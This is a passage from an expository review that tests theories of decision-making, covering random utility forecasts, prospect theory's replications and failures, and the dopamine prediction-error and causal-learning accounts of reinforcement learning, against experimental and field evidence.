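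The full model predicted that 12.3% of these workers would use BART, which was nearly twice the true share and only a little better than the official forecast of 15%. After seeing that the model had failed badly for people who walk to the station, Train deleted that option, removed the four people who had chosen it, and recalculated the other shares. McFadden's published figures, including the famous 6.3%, match this second version for every form of transport. Recalculating like this is a reasonable way to find out which part of a model went wrong, but the 6.3% was not a forecast fixed in advance.

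The close agreement was also partly luck. Judging from the percentages, the sample had about 635 workers, of whom 43 used BART. Sampling error alone is about one percentage point, ten times the gap between 6.3% and 6.2%.

Train considered whether the softmax rule had caused the error. The rule assumes that adding an option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two others. If a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, adding an identical blue bus cuts the predicted chance of driving from a half to a third, though the real chance should hardly change. The rule could therefore make a model exaggerate the use of public transport whenever a new public transport option is added. But two models without this assumption still overpredicted public transport use by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original, so the rule was at most part of the problem.

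A more likely cause was how the model described BART. Train had to assume that, apart from measured differences such as time and cost, walking to BART was like walking to a bus. Data collected after BART opened showed that people found walking to BART less attractive for reasons the model did not measure. He also suspected that the calculated walks to bus stops were too short because they were based on a planned network with more bus lines. McFadden acknowledges that his team was "right for the wrong reasons" to some extent, having overestimated people's willingness to walk. As Aguiar notes in discussing the hidden-domain test, random utility provides a general rule for choosing among options but doesn't specify how to represent them.

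### Predicting a school subsidy

A later test in Mexico had a better standard of comparison, a randomized experiment. In 1997 the government began PROGRESA, which paid poor families if their children attended school. It randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the programme and 186 to serve as controls. Todd and Wolpin (2002), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model of Child Schooling and Fertility*, estimated a model using only families who had not received the payments, then predicted what the payments would do.

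School was free, so the data contained no variation in fees from which to learn how families respond to money. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead. In a simplified version of their model, parents compare the value they place on schooling with the wage $w$ that a child would otherwise earn. If that value has mean $\alpha$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across families, and a grant pays $b$ for attending, then

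$$P(\text{school}) = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{w-b-\alpha}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A grant of 2,000 pesos should have the same effect as a wage that is 2,000 pesos lower. With made-up values of $\alpha=6{,}000$, $\sigma=5{,}000$ and $w=8{,}000$, such a grant would raise attendance from 34% to 50%. The full model also covers decisions about having children, and its parents maximise expected utility over their lifetimes.

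The table compares its predictions with attendance in the villages that received the programme.

| Children | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Girls aged 14–15 | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| Boys aged 14–15 | 65.6% | 61.2% |

These figures are levels of attendance, but a policymaker would care more about how much the subsidy changed them. Among girls aged 12 to 15, attendance rose by 7.9 to 10.3 percentage points in the trial, depending on the method of comparison. The model predicted a rise of 10.1 points for the treatment villages and slightly less than 7.9 for the controls. It predicted a similar rise for boys, but their actual rise was smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The model also tended to underestimate older children's attendance without the subsidy by a few points, so its prediction of boys' attendance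 with the subsidy was accurate partly because this error offset the overestimated rise. Among children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, it overestimated attendance by 7 to 8 points.

The trial's results already existed when Todd and Wolpin made these predictions, and Todd had co-written an earlier analysis of them. They also chose the form of the utility function partly by how well it fitted the families without subsidies. The predictions are therefore a good hold-out test rather than a forecast. The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006), also estimated the model using only data from before the programme began.

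*To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* objects that holding out one arm of a trial is not well grounded as a method, because an ideal statistician would estimate the model from all the data. That advice suits someone who already trusts the model, but a sceptic has reason to prefer holding out an arm because it guards against overfitting.

The successful prediction provides little evidence about the expected utility formula for risk. Todd and Wolpin estimated that utility was almost linear in consumption, so these families behaved as if they hardly minded risk to their income. The trial mainly tested whether parents respond to a grant as they respond to a child's wage, and for girls they roughly did.

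Todd and Wolpin also describe earlier tests with mixed results. In one, a firm offered its older workers a bonus to retire in 1982. A model of forward-looking workers, estimated on earlier data, forecast their response better than a purely statistical model did. In another test, a similar model was better than a statistical model at forecasting who would hold white-collar jobs, but worse for blue-collar jobs.

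### Which claims have passed

Of the three claims, only consistency has passed a demanding test whose terms were fixed in advance, and outside student samples it held only approximately. The expected utility formula failed its clearest test, the Allais choices, and insurance data give little support to the idea that each household has a single level of risk aversion. Random utility predicted held-out data from Mexico well, but its best-known forecast was wrong by almost a factor of two before Train removed the part that had failed.

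## The record of prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky designed prospect theory to explain the Allais choices and several other patterns that expected utility can't, so the theory gets little credit for explaining them. To find fairer tests, we need to know which facts they used to build it.

### The founding facts

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published how students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States answered 20 hypothetical choices, with between 64 and 141 people answering each. The answers departed from expected utility in six ways. People gave extra weight to certainty, as in the Allais choices, and overweighted small probabilities. Their preferences tended to reverse when gains became losses (the reflection effect). They cared more about the difference between $100 and $200 than about that between $1,100 and $1,200. Their choices also depended on whether the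 experimenter described the options as gains or losses, and on how the experimenter divided the choice into stages.

The 1992 version summarised much of this in a "fourfold pattern". The table shows this pattern for lotteries over $25. It gives the sure amount that is as good as each lottery, calculated from the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from their 25 students.

| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
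|---|---|---|
| Average payout, winning $25 | $2.50 | $22.50 |
| Prospect theory, winning $25 | $3.70 | $16.99 |
| Average payout, losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$22.50 |
| Prospect theory, losing $25 | −$3.34 | −$18.71 |

People overpay for a small chance of a gain and undervalue a likely one. They also overpay to avoid an unlikely loss, but when a loss is likely, they would rather gamble than accept a smaller, certain loss. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, matters most when a gamble can bring either.

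### The original choices in 19 countries

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the 20 original choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, updating only the currencies and amounts. When they pooled the countries, 16 of the 17 results (94%) matched those of 1979. In the exception, people now split evenly between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000.

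Of the 304 single-country comparisons, 81% gave a significant result in the original direction, but 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979. Most of the theory's claims are about how answers change from one choice to another. Of the 13 contrasts that tested such changes, 12 replicated in the pooled data and ten replicated in every country. The three that did not replicate in every country all tested the reflection effect, and one of them replicated in only 16% of countries.

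Ruggeri and colleagues preregistered their study but kept 488 people whom they had planned to exclude for answering too slowly. Their conclusions were the same when they applied the registered rule, which left 3,666 people.

They also report that prospect theory can account for 91% of people's pairs of answers and expected utility for only 44%. These percentages overstate prospect theory's advantage because it allows more of the possible answers. Each contrast has four possible pairs of answers, of which expected utility allows two and some version of prospect theory allows three. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would therefore agree with prospect theory 75% of the time and with expected utility 50% of the time. Selten's measure subtracts these chance rates from the observed rates, which gives prospect theory 0.16 and expected utility −0.06, a gap of 0.22 instead of 0.47.

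The successful replication shows that the patterns are real and widespread. A failure would have been very damaging, because prospect theory would have been explaining patterns that weren't there. But the success can't favour prospect theory over the several other theories that fit the same patterns, including BEAST. No one used the 1992 parameters to forecast the percentages in each country, which would have been a new prediction.

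### Gambles designed against the theory

Cumulative prospect theory can never give a higher value to the plainly worse of two gambles, whatever its parameters. Michael Birnbaum's rival theory can, and he used it to construct pairs of gambles for which it predicted that most people would choose the worse one. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) tested these pairs on 100 students in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*.

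The recipe begins with a gamble that pays $96 with a 90% chance and $12 otherwise. To improve it, raise half of the 10% chance of $12 to $14. To make it worse, go back to the start and lower 5 percentage points of the 90% chance of $96 to $90. The results are

- the better gamble: 5% chance of $12, 5% chance of $14, 90% chance of $96
- the worse gamble: 10% chance of $12, 5% chance of $90, 85% chance of $96

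In cumulative prospect theory, splitting the chance of $12 into two halves makes no difference to its total weight, because

$$[w(0.95)-w(0.90)] + [1-w(0.95)] = 1-w(0.90)$$

The starting gamble is therefore worth the same however we divide it. Raising the payoff of one part must increase the gamble's value, and lowering a payoff must reduce it. This is true for every weighting function and every value function that rises with money, so no choice of parameters can reverse the ranking.

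In Birnbaum's theory, splitting does matter. The value of a gamble with three outcomes is a weighted average,

$$V = \frac{\sum_k a_k\,p_k^{0.6}\,x_k}{\sum_k a_k\,p_k^{0.6}}$$

where $a_k$ is 0.51 for the lowest outcome, 0.33 for the middle one and 0.16 for the highest. Because of the exponent, two separate 5% chances count for more than a single 10% chance. In the better gamble, $12 and $14 together take 48% of the weight. In the worse one, $12 takes only 39%, and the middle outcome is now a large sum.

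| | Better gamble | Worse gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory, 1992 parameters | $70.27 | $69.73 |
| Birnbaum's theory | $55.97 | $62.19 |
| Students who chose it | 27% | 73% |

Birnbaum and Navarrete took the parameters for both theories from earlier work, so neither theory could be fitted to the answers. Across four pairs made with this recipe, students chose the worse gamble 70% of the time, with a 95% interval from 65% to 75%. Forty-one students chose it in all four pairs, and only nine never chose it.

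Carelessness can't explain why most of the students chose the worse gamble. Someone who guesses will pick it half the time, so adding guesses to a theory that favours the better gamble can't push the rate above 50%. The same students chose the worse gamble only 4% of the time when the two gambles differed in a single amount or probability. The recipe seems to work by hiding the better gamble's advantage. In later experiments, Birnbaum split the gambles again so that each part of the better one lined up with an equal or worse part of the other, and most people chose the better gamble.

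One possible defence of prospect theory is that people use a shortcut, such as ignoring small differences between outcomes, before they weigh their options. In *A Comparison of Five Models that Predict Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance*, Birnbaum (2005) tested a heuristic account and four quantitative models in seven studies with 1,802 participants. He rejected the heuristic because the rate of bad choices varied systematically with the probabilities.

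The result counts heavily against cumulative prospect theory because a rival predicted it in advance and the theory could not accommodate it. It doesn't prove the rival right, though, because Birnbaum and a colleague soon found other choices that contradicted the formula above. Birnbaum then moved to a related formula with as many parameters as cumulative prospect theory. Kellen, Steiner and colleagues (2020) observe in *Modeling choice paradoxes under risk* that prospect theory has kept its status despite a growing number of results like these.

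### Choices from experience

Prospect theory also predicts less well when people aren't told the probabilities. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev studied this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Some students read a description of each option that included the probabilities. Others could draw outcomes from each option as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

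| Choice | Took the gamble after reading | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, or a sure 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32, or a sure 3 | 48% | 20% |

The rare event is winning nothing in the first gamble and winning 32 in the second. The students who sampled chose as if they gave the rare event too little weight in both choices. With the 1992 parameters, prospect theory predicts that people will choose the sure 3 in the first choice and the gamble in the second, the reverse of what those students mostly did.

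Some of this is bad luck in sampling. In the earlier choice between a sure 7 shekels and a gamble on 16.5, few students can have drawn the 16.5, and someone who has only drawn 6.9 will naturally prefer a sure 7. A defender can say that prospect theory still works if we apply it to the frequencies people saw instead of the true probabilities.

That defence is weaker when people choose 100 times and see the result each time, because they have plenty of chances to encounter the rare event. In the 2010 competition, prospect theory predicted such choices less accurately than a constant prediction of 50% did. If people rely on a few remembered outcomes, that would explain the failure. When an event has a 10% chance of occurring each time, a person who recalls five past results will remember no instance of it 59% of the time.

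Many options come with no numbers, and prospect theory can't forecast choices between them until someone supplies the payoffs and probabilities that readers imagine. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, had a language model turn 1,000 pairs of lotteries into prose. In one pair, a sure payoff of 1 was described as having appealing consistency but no surprisingly high rewards. The other option paid 5 with a 23% chance and 2 otherwise, so it was better whatever happened, but its description mentioned only excitement and a larger possible gain. Someone who had read only the descriptions could reasonably choose the first option. After training on 900 of the pairs, GPT-4o correctly predicted which option most people would choose in 87% of the other 100.

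### How large loss aversion is

Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for loss aversion came from one small group. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Two earlier meta-analyses gave lower figures (Healthcare Economist, *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion*, 2024).

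For each estimate, the last column of the table shows the prize someone would need to accept a coin toss that might lose them $100. The calculation assumes that value rises in a straight line on each side of zero and that the chances of winning and losing get equal weight.

| Source | Evidence | Loss aversion | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 25 students | 2.25 | $225 |
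| Brown and colleagues, 2024 | 150 articles | 1.955 | $196 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, 2014 | 33 studies of brand choice | 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model | $149 or $173 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018 | 17 studies of lotteries | 1.31 | $131 |

All four estimates are above 1, so the direction is fairly secure, but the size is uncertain enough to change a forecast. Someone with a loss aversion of 1.31 would accept a coin toss between winning $150 and losing $100, but someone with 1.955 would refuse it. Brown and colleagues also found that few features of a study were substantially related to its estimate, so a forecaster has little guidance about which number to use.

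Students in the 2015 competition accepted an even bet less often when it was for 50 shekels (34%) than when it was for 1 shekel (49%). Their loss aversion may not have changed with the stakes, however, because a constant loss aversion of 2.25 would produce an even larger drop. With the 1992 parameters, prospect theory gives the small bet a value of −0.60 and the large one −18.8, which a softmax rule with $\beta=0.067$ turns into acceptance rates of 49% and 22%.

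A case where gains outweigh losses would be harder for prospect theory to explain. In *When Gains Loom Larger Than Losses* (2007), Fieke Harinck and colleagues asked people how pleasant or unpleasant it would be to gain or lose various sums. For small sums, people expected the gain to affect them more than the loss. These were ratings of imagined feelings, so they don't show what the same people would choose. But they make it risky to estimate loss aversion from small bets and apply the estimate to someone's savings.

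### Almost 10,000 gambles

When prospect theory predicts badly, its supporters can always suggest a different curve for its utility or weighting function. Peterson and colleagues ruled out this defense by letting a neural network find the best curves for each theory. Their expected utility model could use any utility function, and their prospect theory model could also use any weighting function. The models had 9,831 problems to learn from, compared with fewer than 300 in the largest earlier collection.

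They also trained a network with no built-in theory, which received the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles and could combine them in any way. The accuracy figures below show how often each model correctly predicted which gamble the majority chose.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned utility and weighting functions | 82.33% |
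| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

Prospect theory closes only 27% of the gap between expected utility and the unconstrained network. The weighting function that the network learned also distorted probabilities much less than psychologists usually find. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of problems. Feedback is another likely reason. Prospect theory was meant for choices with known probabilities and no feedback, and Marantz and Plonsky count only 1,039 such problems in the public version of the dataset.

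The most interesting difference is between the theories and the unconstrained network. Expected utility and prospect theory both value each gamble on its own, and only then compare the two. With a softmax rule, this puts a strict limit on what they can predict:

$$\frac{P(A\text{ over }C)}{P(C\text{ over }A)} = \frac{P(A\text{ over }B)}{P(B\text{ over }A)}\times\frac{P(B\text{ over }C)}{P(C\text{ over }B)}$$

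If people choose A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, they have to choose A over C by 6 to 1, whatever the utility and weighting functions are.

To test whether the limit reduced accuracy, Peterson and colleagues built a model that could value a gamble in any way, as long as it ignored the other gamble. This model improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility. Giving the model both gambles at once then produced the largest improvement. They found the same pattern in a second dataset of 1,000 problems with new participants. Most of the benefit came from allowing the utility of one gamble's payoffs to depend on the other gamble's payoffs.

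The result suggests that people don't carry a fixed value for each gamble from one comparison to the next, but it could also arise if values are fixed and people choose more decisively when two gambles are easy to compare. The softmax rule can't separate larger utilities from greater consistency, so a model whose utilities can change from pair to pair would pick up either pattern. The mistakes of inattentive online workers, discussed earlier, could also differ between easy and hard problems. The result rules out independent values combined with one fixed softmax rule, which is how forecasters normally use prospect theory, but it doesn't show which of the two assumptions is wrong.

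The mixture of theories is meant to match the accuracy of the unconstrained network in a form people can understand. It has two utility functions, one with loss aversion and one without, and two weighting functions, one that overweights low probabilities and one that leaves probabilities unchanged. Small networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each function to use. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model bypasses these functions and networks and predicts a fixed share of mistakes.

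In effect, the mixture treats expected utility and prospect theory as descriptions of how people choose in different situations. On held-out problems from the same collection, it predicted individuals' choices slightly better than prospect theory did, with an average squared error of 0.058 against 0.063. The parts that select which function to use are neural networks, so the model explains less than it seems to about why people switch.

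The study also reversed an earlier finding. Cumulative prospect theory did better than the non-cumulative form with only as many problems as older experiments used, but slightly worse with the full dataset. The cumulative form can't predict that people will choose a plainly worse gamble, but they sometimes do, either because of splitting, as in Birnbaum's recipe, or because they aren't paying attention.

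### Preferences or mistakes

If the fourfold pattern expresses how people feel about risk, it should disappear when there is no risk. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one lottery, 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty, and the participant gets the contents of one random box. In what Oprea calls the lottery's mirror, the participant sees the same boxes but gets the average of all 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values the mirror at more or less than $22.50 is making a mistake.

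The participants made mistakes in valuing mirrors, in the same directions as their deviations on lotteries. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who deviated more on lotteries also tended to deviate more on mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62 for deviations in the direction prospect theory predicts. Only 14% of participants showed the patterns with lotteries but not with mirrors. Oprea concludes that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of working out what something is worth.

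In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reply that the experiment was confusing. Three quarters of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts. According to a Data Colada blog post about the comment, 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

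Confusion matters because careless answers can produce a pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose 80% of people value a 10% chance of $25 at exactly $2.50, and the others pick a number between $0 and $25 at random. The random answers raise the average from $2.50 to $4.50. For a 90% chance, they lower it from $22.50 to $20.50. These averages resemble the gains half of the fourfold pattern, even though nobody in the example distorts a probability.

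Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, points out that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that errors fell sharply as people worked through them. More importantly, he finds that the means still show the pattern in mirrors, even among people who made no errors. He calls the median a "knife's edge statistic" for these data because a slightly different share of correct answers would change it. A second Data Colada post defends using the median.

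Both sides' numbers can be correct. In the invented example, carelessness moves the mean but leaves the median at $2.50, because most people still answer correctly. Something similar may have happened among the error-free participants, with most valuing mirrors correctly and a minority making large mistakes. Oprea notes that about 75% of the deviations went in prospect theory's direction. But for his four lotteries over gains, random answers between $0 and $25 would fall on that side 75% to 90% of the time, because it covers more of the range. Carelessness explains the lottery results less well, because the median moved there too. This favours the view that risk itself makes a difference for people who understood the task.

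Oprea's main evidence that behavior on lotteries and mirrors comes from the same shortcuts is the correlation between the two, which he finds is just as strong among people who made no errors. This evidence is inconclusive because a careless person would also deviate on both, and the critics suspect that the correlation reflects such carelessness.

Simple choices avoid the problem, because random answers pull the results towards an even split, not towards the pattern prospect theory predicts. George Wu, who co-wrote the comment, ran an experiment with such choices. With lotteries, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but with mirrors the probability made no difference. Only half of the participants took the lottery with a 10% chance, so the result only partly supports prospect theory. Oprea cites an earlier experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which simple choices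 between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries. Until someone explains why the two experiments gave different results, neither side can claim that simple choices support it.

In a short reply to the blog, Oprea says that his paper doesn't reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour. The dispute is over whether people undervalue a 90% chance, for example, because they dislike risk or because they find it hard to evaluate. The difference matters to a forecaster when the task changes, though it might not otherwise. Oprea found that changing the method of asking for valuations had about four times as much effect as removing the risk, and a preference for risk shouldn't depend on how the experimenter asks.

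Some explanations of the distortion fall between taste and confusion. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) is part of a line of research that traces it to how people represent probabilities. In a simple version, people have only a rough sense of a probability and shade it towards 50%. If they give 80% weight to the stated number and 20% to an even chance, they treat 10% as 18% and 90% as 82%. The averages are the same as for the careless group above, but here the median also shifts, because everyone's answer does.

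*Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) sets out axioms under which people value a lottery at its expected utility plus or minus an amount that depends on its probabilities. Under a further condition, this amount acts as a cost of complexity, which can rise but never fall when one outcome is split into two. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, behaves this way. But Birnbaum's worse gamble has an entropy of 0.52 and the better one only 0.39, so a cost based on entropy would make people even less likely to choose the worse gamble. To replace prospect theory, a complexity theory will have to explain why 73 of his 100 students chose that gamble.

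## The record of reinforcement-learning accounts

Of the four theories, reinforcement learning has the most evidence from the brain, but people often take that evidence to support more than it does. Neuroscientists claim that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, the differences between actual and expected reward. Psychologists claim that people's choices follow the updating rule described earlier, in which these errors change an option's value. A much bolder claim is that people's values, such as caring about their friends or hating waste, are the product of past rewards. Each of these claims could be true without the other two.

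### What dopamine neurons have to do

Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable moments, and a drop of juice always follows a second later. Temporal-difference learning, an algorithm from computer science, predicts reward from moment to moment in situations like this. Its error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at time $t$, $V(s_t)$ is the reward the animal expects from its current situation onwards, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards (it has nothing to do with the $\gamma$ in prospect theory). An error can occur before the animal gets anything, because its prospects have changed. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the errors are as follows.

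| Event | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| The tone sounds | 0 | +1 |
| The juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found this pattern when they recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the cue instead, and they briefly stopped firing if the juice didn't come when it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described the match between these recordings and temporal-difference learning in 1997, and Starkweather and Uchida call it exceptional in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*. Some of the recordings were older than the comparison, but nobody had designed the algorithm to fit neurons, so by Worrall's standard the algorithm deserves credit for those recordings, as relativity does for Mercury's orbit.

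Brain activity can also correlate with one model's errors because it tracks something similar, such as surprise. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean therefore worked out what must be true of any prediction-error signal, whatever the person expects and however much they like each prize. For gambles with two prizes, there are three conditions:

- The better prize produces the stronger signal, whichever gamble it came from.
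- If winning one gamble produces a stronger signal than winning another, then losing the first also produces a stronger signal than losing the second.
- All prizes that the person fully expected produce the same signal.

A pure surprise signal breaks the second condition, because winning is more surprising when the chance of winning was 25% than when it was 75%, but losing is less surprising. Like the revealed-preference test, this test has no parameters to adjust. Rutledge, Dean, Caplin and Glimcher ran it in *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model* (2010), using brain scans of people gambling for money. Activity in the striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine, met all three conditions. Activity in the anterior insula did not, so no prediction-error model can describe it. The scans measured blood flow, not dopamine. In *An MEG signature corresponding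 to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* (2012), Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues applied the same conditions to magnetic recordings of brain activity, which track changes much faster, and again found a signal that met them.

A more surprising prediction came from newer algorithms that learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. They use many predictors, some of which give more weight to good news and some to bad. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A neuron that weighs positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones stops adjusting its prediction $V$ when

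$$3(10-V) = V, \qquad V = 7.5$$

With the weights reversed, the prediction settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 is therefore below the first neuron's prediction and above the second's. So the neurons that give more weight to better-than-predicted rewards should also need a larger reward before their response turns positive.

Will Dabney and colleagues tested this in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), using recordings from mice that other researchers had made for earlier studies. This was therefore a hold-out test and not a forecast, but the prediction was specific enough that the recordings could have contradicted it. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* (2022), Dabney's team found that dopamine neurons differ in both respects, that the two differences are correlated, and that the range of rewards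 can be decoded from the neurons' combined activity. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports the same correlation in primates' anterior cingulate cortex, and also that neurons there differ consistently in how fast they learn from outcomes that are better or worse than expected, which the earlier work had not tested.

### Learning backwards from rewards

An animal could also learn by searching its memory after a reward for what came before it. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) built a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations) on this idea. Suppose a mouse hears ten tones, each followed by a drop of sugar water, and also gets 30 drops with no tone. Every tone leads to sugar water, but a mouse looking back from the drops would find that only 25% of them followed a tone.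 In ANCCR, dopamine signals whether an event is important enough for the animal to look for its cause.

Jeong and colleagues designed eleven experiments for which the two accounts make different predictions, then measured dopamine release in mice. The table shows five of the results.

| Experiment | Prediction error | ANCCR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice new to the laboratory get sugar at random times | Response to sugar shrinks slightly | Response grows | It grew |
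| Some waits between drops are longer than others | Weaker response after a long wait | Stronger response | Stronger |
| The delay between tone and sugar rises from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the tone falls | Little or no change | No significant change |
| A second tone sounds before the first one's sugar arrives | Dopamine dips | Smaller but positive response | Smaller but positive |
| The sugar stops coming | Response to the tone disappears as the mice stop licking | Response persists | It persisted |

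The first result is hard to explain away. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they weren't slowly discovering that they liked sugar. And a prediction error is largest when a reward is completely unexpected, so the response should have been highest at the start.

However, the predictions in the second column depend on how the modeller divides time into states. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) defends prediction errors with an experiment in which mice got extra rewards. The response to the original cue weakened when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a different cue announced them. ANCCR, which works backwards from rewards to cues, predicts a weaker response in both cases, because the original cue precedes the same small share of rewards in each. Temporal-difference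 learning can explain the difference, given suitable states. Unannounced rewards raise the reward expected before the original cue, so the cue increases that expectation by less, whereas announced rewards leave the expectation before the cue unchanged. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concluded that the result reaffirms prediction errors.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) answers that the mice may have treated the two cues as roughly the same. Every announced reward would then still have followed "a cue", which would protect the original association. This explanation is possible but needs its own test. Each side now relies on an assumption, not part of its core theory, about what the mice regard as the same situation.

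The best recent evidence for ANCCR is that animals need proportionally fewer trials to learn when the trials are further apart. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of mice to expect sugar after a tone. The group that waited 60 seconds between trials learned after 94 trials on average, and the group that waited 600 seconds learned after 8.8. Both groups therefore needed about an hour and a half, and the extra trials did not speed up learning. The dopamine response to the tone also took a tenth as many trials to appear in the 600-second group. With electric shocks, tripling the interval cut the number of trials to a third.

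A temporal-difference model can fit these results if the modeller makes the learning rate ten times higher for the second group, but the learning rate is a free parameter and the theory doesn't require that value. In ANCCR, learning happens when a reward arrives and depends on the time since the last one, so the rule follows from the model. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024) also found that a causal-learning model fit data from rats better than a standard reinforcement-learning model did.

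The dispute was still open in 2026. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced mice's water rewards with direct stimulation of their dopamine fibres. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports their finding as support for the standard model. Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory has produced much of the evidence for ANCCR, and Naoshige Uchida's has produced much of the defence of prediction errors. An experiment by a third laboratory, with both models' code registered in advance, would be more convincing than another experiment from either.

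### One person, three learning rates

If people's choices follow an updating rule, we would hope that a person's learning rate in one task helps predict how they learn in another. Eckstein and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* with 291 people aged 8 to 30, who did three learning tasks in one session. In the first, they learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, and the right answer was rewarded 70% of the time. In the second, one of two boxes gave a reward 75% of the time and the other never did, and the boxes swapped roles without warning. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, and the right button was always rewarded.

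Absolute values didn't carry over at all. The table shows the average learning rate after a good outcome and how many rewards in a row would move an option's value halfway to its final level.

| Task | Learning rate | Rewards to get halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 0.22 | 3 |
| Boxes | 0.77 | 1 |
| Buttons | 0.07 | 10 |

Parameters differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. A forecaster who used someone's learning rate from the box task to predict their choices in the button task would be badly wrong.

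Even so, people who learn faster than others in one task may also do so in another. The table below shows how well each parameter in one task predicted the same parameter in another, after allowing for age. A value of 1 would be a perfect prediction, and starred values are statistically significant.

| Parameter | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and buttons | Boxes and buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
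| Noise in choices | 0.28* | 0.19* | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, good outcomes | 0.13* | 0.23* | −0.07 |
| Learning rate, bad outcomes | – | – | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | – | 0.10 | – |

Noise partly carried over between tasks. The paper's abstract reports no evidence that learning rates carried over, but its results show that between the more similar tasks, the learning rate for good outcomes carried over about as well as noise did. The learning rate for bad outcomes did not carry over, and if anything the link was negative. The strongest link in the table, 0.28, accounts for at most about 8% of the differences between people.

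To check whether the links were weak because the estimates were poor, Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who had the same parameters in all three tasks and analysed them in the same way. The links showed up every time in the simulated data, and most of the real ones were significantly weaker.

Even the changes with age differed between the tasks. Between childhood and adulthood, the learning rate for bad outcomes rose in the button task, but in the box task it fell until about age 13 to 15 and then recovered somewhat. Eckstein and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks themselves. It helps to learn quickly from a failed button, because it is always the wrong one, but more slowly from a failed box, because even the right box fails a quarter of the time. On that reading, the learning rate partly measures how well someone has adapted to the task, and isn't a fixed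 trait of the person.

### Learning without learned values

People can also solve the button task by remembering which button worked, so the model for that task combines working memory with a slower value-learning process. Anne Collins, who co-wrote the study, later asked whether the slower process learns values at all. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning* (2025), she reanalysed seven datasets from similar tasks, with 594 participants. The model that best explained the data combined working memory with a habit process that strengthens whatever action the person takes, whether or not it is rewarded.

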